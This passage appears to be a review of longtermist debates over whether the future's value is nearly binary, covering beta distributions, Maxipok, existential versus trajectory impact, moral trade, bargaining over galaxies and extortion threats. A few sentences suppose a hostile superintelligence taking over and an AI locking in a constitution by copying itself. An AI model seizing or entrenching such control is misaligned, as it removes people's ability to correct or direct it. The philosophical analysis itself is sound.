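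The loguniform example also shows that intermediate futures can be improbable and still account for most of the expected value. A future worth 50% of the maximum is less likely than one worth 1%, but it contributes more when it happens, and for this distribution the two effects cancel exactly. Intervals of equal width between 0% and 100% of the maximum therefore contribute equally to expected value. Futures between 1% and 99% have only 4% of the probability but 98% of the expected value.

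A modest chance of convergence changes this. If the future has a 10% chance of reaching the maximum, and value otherwise follows the even spread, the top group accounts for about 93% of the expected value. With a 1% chance, it accounts for just over half. Stein-Perlman's heuristic therefore holds only if near-optimal futures are much more likely than middling ones; it isn't enough for middling futures to be rare.

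### How extreme "nearly binary" is

Grilo illustrated the question with beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. He assumed that value can't be negative and set the average at one half of the maximum, which makes the curve's two parameters equal. Calling both of them a, the probability density at value x is proportional to:

x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(a−1)

When a is 1, every value is equally likely. As a falls towards zero, probability moves to the two ends.

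| Both parameters | Below 1% | Between 1% and 99% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 87% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 48% | 4.5% | 48% |

The curve for 0.1 looks like two spikes with almost nothing between them, but more than a third of the probability lies in the middle. The parameters have to be around 0.01 for the middle to have less than 5%. Many people who describe the future as all or nothing probably have something like the 0.1 curve in mind, which is very different from what Stein-Perlman claims.

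Grilo's average of one half is based on the philosopher Toby Ord's guess in *The Precipice* that humanity has about a 50% chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually achieving something close to the best future open to it. But a 50% chance of success implies an average value of one half only if success is worth about 1 and failure about 0, so Grilo's choice of average already assumes a nearly binary future. If many failures had some value, the same 50% chance would imply a higher average.

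athowes raised a more general doubt in response to a similar division of futures into good and optimal ones. The value of the future would be essentially continuous, athowes thought, so anyone who sorts futures into two kinds should explain why the distribution has two peaks. Some great futures might also be several orders of magnitude better than other great futures. Stein-Perlman's premises are an attempt at the explanation athowes wanted, and most of the dispute about them concerns convergence.

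### Would those who aim at the good agree?

Charlie Guthmann, who also commented on Grilo's post, found the claim about near-zero futures much less bold than the claim about near-optimal ones. He argued that reaching 99% would require a single society to control everything within reach, or all the other societies there to share its values. He saw no obvious reason why societies would want the same things, even after ideal reflection.

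The people who control a society's resources would also have to agree, since the society would miss the threshold if just over 1% of those resources went to worthless ends. A single ruler could settle the disagreement, but this would require an explanation of how that ruler came to power and why they would care about maximising value.

Guthmann doubts that superintelligence would solve ethics, because he doubts that ethics has a correct solution. He finds it uninteresting to define the good as whatever future people work out with the help of advanced AI, since that comes close to making the claim true by definition. And even if there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, societies with advanced AI won't necessarily all agree about them.

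He also thought that humanity would have to finish all this in roughly the first hundredth of the time available. This is his weakest objection. If value built up evenly over ten billion years, a hundredth of that would be 100 million years, and a civilisation that spent a million years thinking about ethics would lose only 0.01% of the total.

Stein-Perlman answered that he expects strong coordination, that he expects things to happen fast on the astronomical scale, and that by "optimal future" he means one in which humanity acts optimally. His reply about speed seems adequate. On coordination, he repeats his premise without defending it, and coordination wouldn't be enough because a perfectly coordinated society can have the wrong values.

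In another comment, Guthmann compared an AI that drops single-celled organisms on every livable planet with one that builds the same kind of colony everywhere, full of digital people. He said the quality of life in different places would be much more correlated in the second case. If each of a million seeded planets independently has an even chance of turning out perfect or worthless, the total value will almost certainly be between 49.8% and 50.2% of the maximum. If one design with the same even chance fills every planet, the total will be either the maximum or zero. So even if each part of a future is all or nothing, the whole is binary only if the parts succeed or fail together.

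### A wide basin of attraction

Stein-Perlman claims that the future will probably be near-optimal or near-worthless. Dichotomy, as *Beyond Existential Risk* defines it, adds that nothing we do can move the future out of these two clusters. MacAskill and Assadi trace the idea to two remarks by Bostrom. He first said that the concept of existential risk is most helpful when the likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less helpful when many equally plausible futures vary continuously. He later said that extinction is quite dichotomous, and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would over time "asymptote to the optimal track".

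MacAskill and Assadi take the second remark to mean that any civilisation good enough to reach, say, 1% of the possible value will go on to reach 90%. They compare this to gravity, where an object that comes close enough to a planet goes into orbit or crashes, an object further away escapes, and none stays suspended in between. Similarly, a society beyond some ethical threshold might drift towards the best form, while others drift towards zero value.

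In an extreme version of this view, nearly every civilisation that survives ends up in roughly the same state. This could happen because people inevitably discover what is right and act on it, or because cultural evolution pushes every society towards one arrangement that is far from ideal.

MacAskill and Assadi reply with the case of an immortal dictator who controls everything. Evolutionary pressure can't constrain a ruler with no rivals, so society would depend on what the dictator wants. The dictator might learn what is good and not care. If learning what is good would inevitably change the dictator's motives, the dictator could avoid learning it to protect their present aims. Even without a dictator, people might fail to find the moral truth, ignore it, or be unable to act on it because of earlier decisions. Future people will probably also understand evolutionary forces and could coordinate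 to resist them.

This is a good reply to the extreme version, but it is weaker against a view with two clusters, because a defender who accepts orthogonality can put the indifferent dictator in the lower cluster. To fill the gap between the clusters, MacAskill and Assadi need a ruler who cares somewhat about the good, and perhaps devotes 30% of the galaxies to it and the rest to monuments. Whether a ruler would divide resources like that depends on how preferences change as people become extremely rich.

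### What people want when they own galaxies

Economists call a person's utility quasilinear if it has this form:

U = f(x) + g(y)

Here x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral goods. Each extra unit she spends on herself is worth less to her than the last, while each extra unit she spends on moral goods is worth about the same. Once she is wealthy enough, another unit for herself is worth less to her than another unit for moral goods, so she spends any further wealth on moral goods.

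Suppose a person's utility is 1,000,000 × ln(x) + y, where x is the number of galaxies she keeps for herself and y is the number she gives to promoting the good. One more galaxy for herself adds about 1,000,000/x to her utility, while one more given away adds 1. She therefore gives nothing until she has a million galaxies, then gives away everything beyond that. With all 20 billion reachable galaxies, she would give away 99.995% of them. People's selfish behaviour today is therefore weak evidence about what they would do with astronomical wealth. If nearly everyone has even a slight preference for the good, nearly all resources might eventually go to it.

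MacAskill and Assadi give several answers. Some selfish desires may be close to linear, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies as other people collect stamps. Competition can also use up resources without limit. Someone who wants to be richer than as many people as possible stops wanting more wealth once she is the richest, but if many people want to be the richest, they can keep trying to overtake each other. And people with linear moral preferences may be wrong about morality, and might, for example, cover the galaxies with temples to their favoured god.

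These answers show that quasilinear preferences don't guarantee a good future, but they give little reason to expect a middling one. Suppose the woman in the example also values temples, at 1.01 per galaxy. She now gives temples everything she previously gave to the good. If she valued them at 0.99, she would give them nothing. Linear preferences push each person towards an extreme, so for any one ruler they fit the prediction of a near-optimal or near-worthless future quite well. Middling futures become likely when several people with different linear preferences each control some of the resources.

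In the forum discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested another way people might converge. People who want to do whatever is right will be uncertain about what that is, so they can share their evidence, and theorems about rational agreement suggest that their opinions will then tend to converge. The argument doesn't cover people who want a particular thing they believe is right, such as helping chickens or cows, because no amount of shared information will make them want the same thing. The best-known of these theorems also assume that people start from the same prior beliefs, which seems doubtful for people with very different moral outlooks. Even if the argument works, it shows only that people who want to do whatever is right would create similar futures, and they might all be similarly mistaken.

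### Why Dichotomy would matter for what to do

Bostrom proposed that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule Maxipok. He had previously written that, for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

An existential catastrophe either prematurely wipes out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently destroys most of what that life could have achieved. It can happen without human extinction. A hostile superintelligence could cause one by taking over and creating a future of almost no value, even if it kept some humans alive as we keep giant pandas. A totalitarian world state that nobody ever escaped would also be an existential catastrophe.

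The rule therefore covers more than survival. Grilo had initially suggested that a binary future would favour reducing existential risk over changing civilisation's trajectory. Stefan Schubert replied that someone who believes value is binary, and that we will get almost none of it unless we settle space, might campaign for space settlement, which some people would call a trajectory change. Schubert also denied that efforts to change people's values have little impact if the future is binary. Grilo agreed that such efforts might be an effective way to reduce existential risk.

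To see what Dichotomy contributes, MacAskill and Assadi divide the impact of an action x into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript b stands for a baseline action, such as wasting the time or money. With the value of a catastrophe set at zero:

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

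They call the part before the plus sign existential impact, because it comes from a change in the chance of catastrophe. They call the rest trajectory impact, because it comes from a change in how good the future is if catastrophe is avoided. If surviving futures all have nearly the same high value, then Kₓ can barely differ from K_b, and nearly all the impact we can have is existential. An action that is close to the best overall must then also be close to the best at avoiding catastrophe, which is their precise version of Maxipok.

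They test the rule with a world that has to decide whether to form a strong world government. Small terrorist groups can now kill everyone, and a world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation at all later times by 5%. If K_b is 1, the sum is:

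(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Maxipok implies that we should form the government, even though the world would lose five times as much as the government saves. The gain would equal the loss only if the government removed a 5% extinction risk.

Whether Maxipok rejects the government depends on how the 5% is lost. Suppose the government has a 95% chance of doing no harm and a 5% chance of becoming a tyranny that destroys everything of value. The expected loss is the same, but P falls from 0.99 to 0.95 and K stays at 1, so Maxipok now correctly rejects the government. Someone who accepts Dichotomy will say that real losses are mostly like this, because a future outside the upper cluster must be in the lower one. In MacAskill and Assadi's version, the loss is mild, certain and permanent, which is possible only if the future's value can vary without a catastrophe.

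The width of the upper cluster also matters. In Stein-Perlman's near-optimal group, moving the future from 99% to 100% of the optimum is worth as much as cutting the risk of a near-worthless future by one percentage point. Someone whose best project would reduce existential risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point could do better by improving surviving futures by a tenth of a percent. MacAskill and Assadi don't challenge the assumption that differences within a cluster are too small to matter. For that assumption to hold, the differences must be small compared with the changes in risk that people can achieve, which is a much stricter test than being small compared with the gap between clusters.

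The split between existential and trajectory impact also depends partly on an accounting convention. Suppose a project raises P from 0.5 to 1 and K from 0.1 to 1. The formula counts 0.05 of the gain as existential impact and 0.90 as trajectory impact. If you multiply the change in P by the new value of K, and the change in K by the old value of P, the existential share becomes 0.50 and the trajectory share 0.45. The total is 0.95 either way. In the world-government case, the choice hardly matters because the changes are small.

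### Uncertainty about Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi think that uncertainty counts against Dichotomy even if the arguments for it are fairly good. We don't know whether civilisations will converge, whether value has an upper bound, or how much better the best uses of resources are than the rest. If you average a distribution that has two clusters with others that don't, the result gives some probability to values in the middle. For example, someone might be 80% confident that the future will be worth exactly 0 or 1, and otherwise think every value between them equally likely. That person should give nearly 20% probability to futures worth between 0.01 and 0.99.

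They admit that this argument is too quick. If the best futures are far better when Dichotomy is true than when it is false, the worlds where it is true may account for most of the expected value. Someone who believes this could reasonably act as if Dichotomy were true even while doubting it.

For the basin of attraction, that reply might rely on moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Perhaps a wide basin exists only if moral realism is true, and perhaps much less is at stake if it is false. MacAskill and Assadi find the claim about stakes hard to assess, but they deny that realism implies a wide basin. People who expected a moral argument to change their minds could commit their resources to some other purpose beforehand, or avoid hearing the argument. More probably, they wouldn't care enough about morality to do everything it required.

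A commenter doubted the claim about stakes. Many philosophers who reject realism still think that you should help the poor even if you didn't want to, so they needn't agree that less is at stake.

The other defences of Dichotomy don't do much better. None of the methods MacAskill and Assadi consider for comparing moral theories makes the best future more valuable on a view with a reasonably low upper bound than on an unbounded view. Some give extra weight to the view that the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, but they give even more weight to more extreme versions of that view, as the discussion of narrow targets explained.

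How much this uncertainty should change what people do also depends on how much each project open to them can achieve. The person who is 80% confident in Dichotomy might have to choose between two projects. The first reduces the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If surviving futures are worth 1 when Dichotomy is true and 0.5 on average when it is false, this adds 0.0009 in expected value. The second does nothing if Dichotomy is true but raises the value of the future by 0.01 if it is false, which adds 0.002 in expected value. If it raised the value by only 0.003, it would add 0.0006, and the first project would be better.

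### Defences of the rule

One could give up Dichotomy and argue that the effects of everything except an existential catastrophe will eventually fade, as those of past wars and empires may. MacAskill and Assadi answer that this would support a narrower rule than Maxipok. The effects of a dictatorship could fade too, so the only thing left to protect would be the survival of the civilisation that humans started. That rule would give no reason to work on preventing an AI takeover, since a civilisation run by AI would still be one that humans started.

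They also think this century is at least as likely to bring a lock-in, a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, as to bring extinction. An AI told to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check itself against them for as long as civilisation lasts. A commenter objected that such an AI would still gather new evidence, which might change its methods or even the meaning of the concepts in its goals. The commenter added that rational agents have reasons to randomise some of their actions, so over a very long time chance might end the lock-in.

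In a separate forum comment, MacAskill gave a rough estimate of below 1% for the chance that an event by 2100 prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, partly because technologically capable life would probably evolve again if humans died out. He put the chance above 50% that an event by 2100 meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation, though somewhat lower if the effect has to be predictable. These figures count heavily against caring only about survival, but much less against Maxipok, because the second estimate includes takeovers and tyrannies bad enough to be existential catastrophes.

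Cotton-Barratt gave the fullest defence in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments. He objects to calling Maxipok false, because Bostrom described it as at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", and a rule of thumb can't be true or false. He argues that critics should therefore ask how often the rule gives good answers, compared with other rules the same people could have followed. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi chose a very strong version of Maxipok, which needed an implausibly strong version of Dichotomy to support it. He doubts that Bostrom would have accepted either at the time.

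Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker version of Dichotomy much more attractive. He suggests that most lock-ins that would predictably move us away from the best outcomes would leave us with a world less than 10% as good as we could otherwise have had. These lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes themselves. He accepts some exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

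His version still works with many exceptions if they are mild. Suppose one harmful lock-in in ten is drastic and loses 95% of the future's value, while the other nine lose 5% each. The drastic one still accounts for about two thirds of the expected loss, so a rule that concentrates on drastic losses would do fairly well. But if the other nine lose 40% each, the drastic one accounts for only about a fifth. How well Maxipok works as a rule of thumb therefore depends on how many lock-ins would lose something like a third or a half of the value, and nobody in the discussion estimates that.

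Cotton-Barratt also objects that an example in which Maxipok fails doesn't show what to do instead. Before discarding the rule, he would want practical guidance for finding better actions and an argument that people who followed that guidance would do better on average. As an alternative, MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges", meaning events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Their suggestions include clauses that force governments to renew major treaties on digital rights or space resources, and a temporary ban on claiming resources beyond Earth. Cotton-Barratt welcomes these suggestions but says MacAskill and Assadi don't argue directly that pursuing them would be better than following Maxipok.

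Another commenter thought that Maxipok's main advantage might be political. The United States, China and Russia could agree not to do things that would end the world, since such an agreement doesn't seem to commit any of them to a particular future. They would find it much harder to agree on which values, or even which way of making decisions, to make permanent.

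## Futures shared between groups with different values

Groups that can't agree on which values to make permanent might divide the galaxies instead, roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses this possibility as a general argument against Dichotomy, the claim that the future will be superb or nearly worthless whatever anyone does. If value is linear in resources and only one group makes what is truly valuable, the future could be worth anything from almost nothing to the best possible, depending on that group's share.

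This argument holds even if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any other, because a group that puts 30% of the galaxies to that use secures 30% of the value. It also holds if most societies drift towards the best form, as long as some don't. People could therefore make the future slightly better by slightly increasing the right group's share, without preventing any catastrophe.

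If two groups with linear, unrelated aims each hold half the resources, each gets 50% of its optimum. With N equal groups, each gets 1/N of its optimum, so a hundred groups get 1% each, which is the threshold for what Stein-Perlman calls near-zero.

Dividing power doesn't by itself lower the expected value of the future. Suppose every powerful person independently has a 1% chance of having the right values. A single ruler gives a 1% chance of the optimum and a 99% chance of nothing. If a hundred people have equal shares, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them has the right values, but on a linear view the expected value is still 1% of the optimum. This equality may not hold if the hundred people can trade.

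### Trading away what you don't need

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) discusses exchanges that are possible because people's moral views differ. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian, and each thinks the world is better for it. Two colleagues who were each about to give $1,000 to opposite sides of a fight over gun control could also trade by sending the $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

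Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies the idea to galaxies. Suppose most people have common-sense values and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while the minority filled every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

For example, suppose the first group's value is a/(a + 0.000001), where a is its share of all resources, and the second group's value equals its share. Each group starts with half. If the first group keeps only a thousandth of the total and the second gets the rest, the first group's value falls from 0.999998 to 0.999, while the second group's rises from 0.5 to 0.999.

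The first group gains almost nothing from more galaxies, so it needs some other reason to trade. Forethought suggests that it might care about particular places, such as our own solar system, or want its resources soon. It might also dislike risk, and distant galaxies might already be occupied by aliens. A group with these preferences could give up its claims to distant galaxies in return for secure rights to nearby ones.

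Diminishing returns can also create gains from trade between groups that don't differ in these ways. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) analyses two types of agent that start with equal resources and can invest in each other's values. Suppose each group has one unit of resources and gets √x when either group invests x in its values. Working alone, each gets 1. If both split their resources equally between the two sets of values, each gets √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41. But this gain depends on returns diminishing separately in each group's territory. If they diminished with the total invested across both territories, each group would get √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, the same as working alone.

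### When both groups want everything

Two groups with linear values will both want every galaxy, so they can gain only from a hybrid, meaning a use of resources that serves both. Forethought gives the example of hedonists, who care only about bliss, and objective-list theorists who care mainly about wisdom. They might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. If this gave each group 80% of the value it could get with all the resources, both would prefer it to an even split, which would give each 50%.

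A hybrid can help a minority even more. Suppose one group holds 90% of the resources and the other 10%. The larger group won't agree to devote all the resources to the 80% hybrid, but it can agree to devote some. In the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of bargaining, the two sides choose the deal with the highest product of their gains. Here, 31% of the resources go to the hybrid and the rest to the larger group. The larger group's value rises from 90% to about 94% of its optimum, and the smaller group's from 10% to 25%.

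Whether the orthogonality of goods rules out such hybrids depends on how strong a version of it is true. The version about by-products implies that the best way to produce bliss yields almost no wisdom, but a hybrid needn't be the best way to produce either. In the earlier example, where a bare mind took 8 units of energy and bliss and knowledge 1 more each, the same energy could run ten minds with only one good or nine with both, so the hybrid is worth 90% to each side. The result changes if minds take less energy:

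| Energy to run a bare mind | Value of the hybrid to each group | Gain over an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90% | 80% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | None |

The by-product rate is zero in every row. The gain comes entirely from the energy that the two goods can share.

Stein-Perlman relies on a stronger version of orthogonality, in which no reasonably efficient way of promoting the good is also an efficient way of promoting anything else. If he is right, orthogonality limits what groups can gain from bargaining as well as how much value arises by accident. The hedonists and their neighbours could then do no better than divide the galaxies between them.

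People with similar values aren't necessarily good trading partners. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods at once, so they each probably have more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with each other. Two utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best could be in the same position as Annie and Bob.

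### Something everyone wants a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that a hybrid can at most double the value two equal parties get. A hundredfold gain would need a hybrid nearly ideal for a hundred different sets of values. The essay suggests looking instead for what Paul Christiano calls moral public goods, things that many people want to exist for moral reasons but nobody wants enough to fund alone.

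Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as new civilisations of flourishing people, and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations. Without a deal, each uses her galaxy to simulate herself. If they all agree to create flourishing civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something she values a thousandth as much, so the result is a thousand times better by her own standards. In general, the gain is the number of people divided by the ratio of how much each values her own simulations to how much she values the civilisations. The deal doesn't require a hybrid of the two goods, so it works even if they are perfectly orthogonal.

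A million owners with different main aims could still end up using every galaxy for the same purpose, which complicates the argument from divided resources. The future would be near-optimal if that purpose were the best one. But if the owners agreed on something slightly different, such as happy humanlike minds when other minds could flourish far more with the same resources, they could lose most of the value in every galaxy.

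The deal is also hard to arrange, because each person would most like the others to switch while she keeps her own galaxy for herself. A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if one person refuses. If 90% is enough, each person can hope that enough others will sign without her. Someone might even alter her own mind to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask her to pay for it. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely but keeping governments that can tax people to fund such goods. It admits that the deal might not attract people who spend a fixed fraction of their budget on moral causes whatever the price, as many seem to do today.

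### Will there be anyone to bargain with?

The grand bargain that Stein-Perlman mentions, to maximise something like min(x, y), would produce a future that is neither near-optimal nor near-zero in value. Extra x doesn't raise min(x, y) without extra y, so the civilisation makes equal amounts of both. If nothing provides both goods at once, and they take the same resources to make, each gets half the resources. Someone who cares only about x, and values it linearly, then gets 50% of the optimum.

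He doubts that agents with different values will still have bargaining power after technology matures, because he expects something close to a single decision-maker, or else powerful agents who all agree or all want things of almost no value.

Both expectations have some merit. People might hand control to AI or create a permanent world government this century, and either could leave one decision-maker in charge. If everyone with power wants something worthless, such as paperclips or temples, a compromise between them will be worthless too, however many of them there are.

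A world government could serve more than one set of values. It could enforce contracts between groups and protect each group's share, which might help different values survive. The groups could also bargain early, while power is still widely spread. Forethought thinks superintelligence could make contracts ironclad, in which case a group might keep its agreed share even after losing the power it had when it bargained. Stein-Perlman's condition about bargaining power after technology matures therefore seems too strict.

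The groups' values may also stay different. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start together and each walk 10 metres are still close, but after 100 miles a slight difference in direction puts them far apart. People may also choose AI advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do with human advisers, and so never seriously question their starting views.

Even if several groups keep their power, those with the right values might hold very little of it. Forethought's rough guess is that if 1 person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences. With one altruist in a thousand, that is 1%. If people with linear preferences control nearly all the galaxies in equal shares, and there are no useful trades, the future is then worth at most about 1% of the optimum. With one altruist in a hundred,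 the limit is about 10%.

A lone ruler might still be able to trade, in a sense, with distant rulers. The two-group model above is based on evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that your choice is evidence about what similar agents will choose in places you can never reach. A ruler who funds something that many kinds of mind value can therefore expect distant rulers who reason similarly to fund it too. This could push a ruler away from private projects, but only if the ruler accepts a controversial theory of rational choice.

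### Would groups that only expand take everything?

Divided control might not last if competition favours groups that care only about growth. Carl Shulman's *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) explores this with two imaginary civilisations that start colonising space near each other at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn stars into rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. If the two split space evenly without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all. If the Locusts inevitably take almost everything, there is little anyone can do to save the value the Eudaimonians would have created.

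Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would spread almost as fast as the Locusts, because they can expand at full speed and start making happy lives only after they reach the most distant accessible galaxies. Their self-copying probes just have to carry an extra instruction to do this. The probes need vast stores of data anyway, so the instruction might increase their memory by only a billionth and slow them by about a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

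The expansion of the universe puts galaxies beyond a few billion light years out of reach, so the probes run out of reachable galaxies long before a handicap of a trillionth matters. Without this limit, even so small a handicap would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones.

Rapid expansion may produce almost no happiness as a by-product. But a civilisation can pursue both expansion and happiness with very little loss, because it can use the same stars first for expansion and afterwards for happiness.

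The Locusts might also burn whole solar systems to speed up their frontier slightly. Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to do the same at first, when a small boost in speed could still let them reach many more galaxies. As the accessible universe fills up, they would have less reason to continue, and they would have no reason to burn the last systems they reached.

The economist Robin Hanson agreed that a patient group could keep a large share, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another commenter worried that the probes' goals would mutate, or that defending the stars would use up everything they yielded. Shulman had already argued that error-correcting codes make mutation far rarer in computers than in animals. On defence, he noted that interstellar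 distances are large and that a threatened group could at least use its resources quickly, after which the commenter was less pessimistic.

These replies seem to show that caring about happiness needn't be a serious competitive disadvantage. But this matters only if someone sends out Eudaimonian probes, and the same commenter doubted that anyone would pay for them.

### What could spoil a deal

Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade today. If Paul agrees to stop eating meat as part of a trade with Victoria, she has to trust that he has stopped and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Better monitoring could solve the first problem, but the second depends on what Paul would have done without the deal. In a trade between groups sharing a galaxy, one group could pretend to want something terrible so that others would offer it something in return for not doing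 it.

Some people's values may also make them unwilling to trade. Someone who thinks lying or killing is always wrong can't offer to do either, and someone who believes certain places are sacred may refuse to sell them at any price. Ord thinks such constraints still leave many trades possible, and that a strict rule against breaking promises could even help by making someone a more reliable trading partner. He is less convincing about a duty to avoid doing wrong yourself, because someone who cares mainly about not eating meat herself has relatively little to gain from Paul becoming vegetarian.

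Other obstacles come from how people make decisions together. If very few people hold power, it may be that none of them has the right values. Under majority rule, voters who find artificial bliss distasteful could ban it in every galaxy, although they would lose nothing by allowing it somewhere far away.

Threats are probably the most serious danger. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat vast numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his galaxies. Whether he gives in or refuses, he is likely to end up worse off than if Alice had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

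Suppose people spend 1% of all resources carrying out the worst possible threats and use the rest perfectly. If bads weigh the same as goods, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If they weigh a hundred times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction.

Forethought assesses how likely trade is to lead to a mostly-great future under different theories of value. "Joint" and "separate" refer to the two ways, discussed earlier, of combining goods with bads.

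| The correct view | If nobody carries out threats | If threats use a small but meaningful share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above, joint, bads not much weightier than goods | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded above, joint, bads much weightier | Likely | Unlikely |
| Bounded above, separate | Likely | Unlikely, and the total may be negative |
| Linear, bads not much weightier | Unlikely without good hybrids | Unlikely without good hybrids |
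| Linear, bads much weightier | Unlikely without good hybrids | Unlikely |

Trade therefore helps most when the correct view is easy to satisfy, but most views of that kind are also very vulnerable to threats. Forethought says it hasn't studied threats in much depth and that little public research exists, partly because writing about threats could encourage people to make them. It isn't confident that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

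### When a small share might be enough

On a view that puts a low upper bound on value, a small share of the galaxies can secure most of the possible value, provided the other groups don't produce bads. A small share might also be enough if some goods are essential, but this depends on whether the goods have to occur together.

Suppose a group that remembers friendship controls 1% of the resources, and everyone else makes every good except friendship. If all the goods have to be present within each territory, the other 99% is worthless, and the future gets 1% of the optimal value. If the goods only have to exist somewhere in the universe, the group can spend its whole share on friendship and make everyone else's goods count. The table shows how much of the optimum the future then achieves, with equally weighted goods that take the same resources to make:

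| How the goods combine | Two goods in total | Ten goods in total |
|---|---|---|
| Within each territory | 1% | 1% |
| Across the universe, with only the scarcest good counting | 2% | 10% |
| Across the universe, as a weighted product | 20% | 87% |

If a future's value is a weighted product of ten goods, 1% of the resources turns a worthless future into one that is near-optimal by many people's standards, though that future falls just short of MacAskill and Moorhouse's threshold for a near-best future.

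Few of the goods in this debate plausibly benefit a whole future just by existing somewhere in it. A friendless person gains nothing from friendships between strangers in another galaxy, and a galaxy of unconscious machines doesn't become valuable because neighbouring galaxies contain conscious beings. Variety is a better candidate because it is a relation among lives. But if a good only has to exist somewhere in the universe, distant aliens may already have supplied it, so forgetting it here might do little harm.
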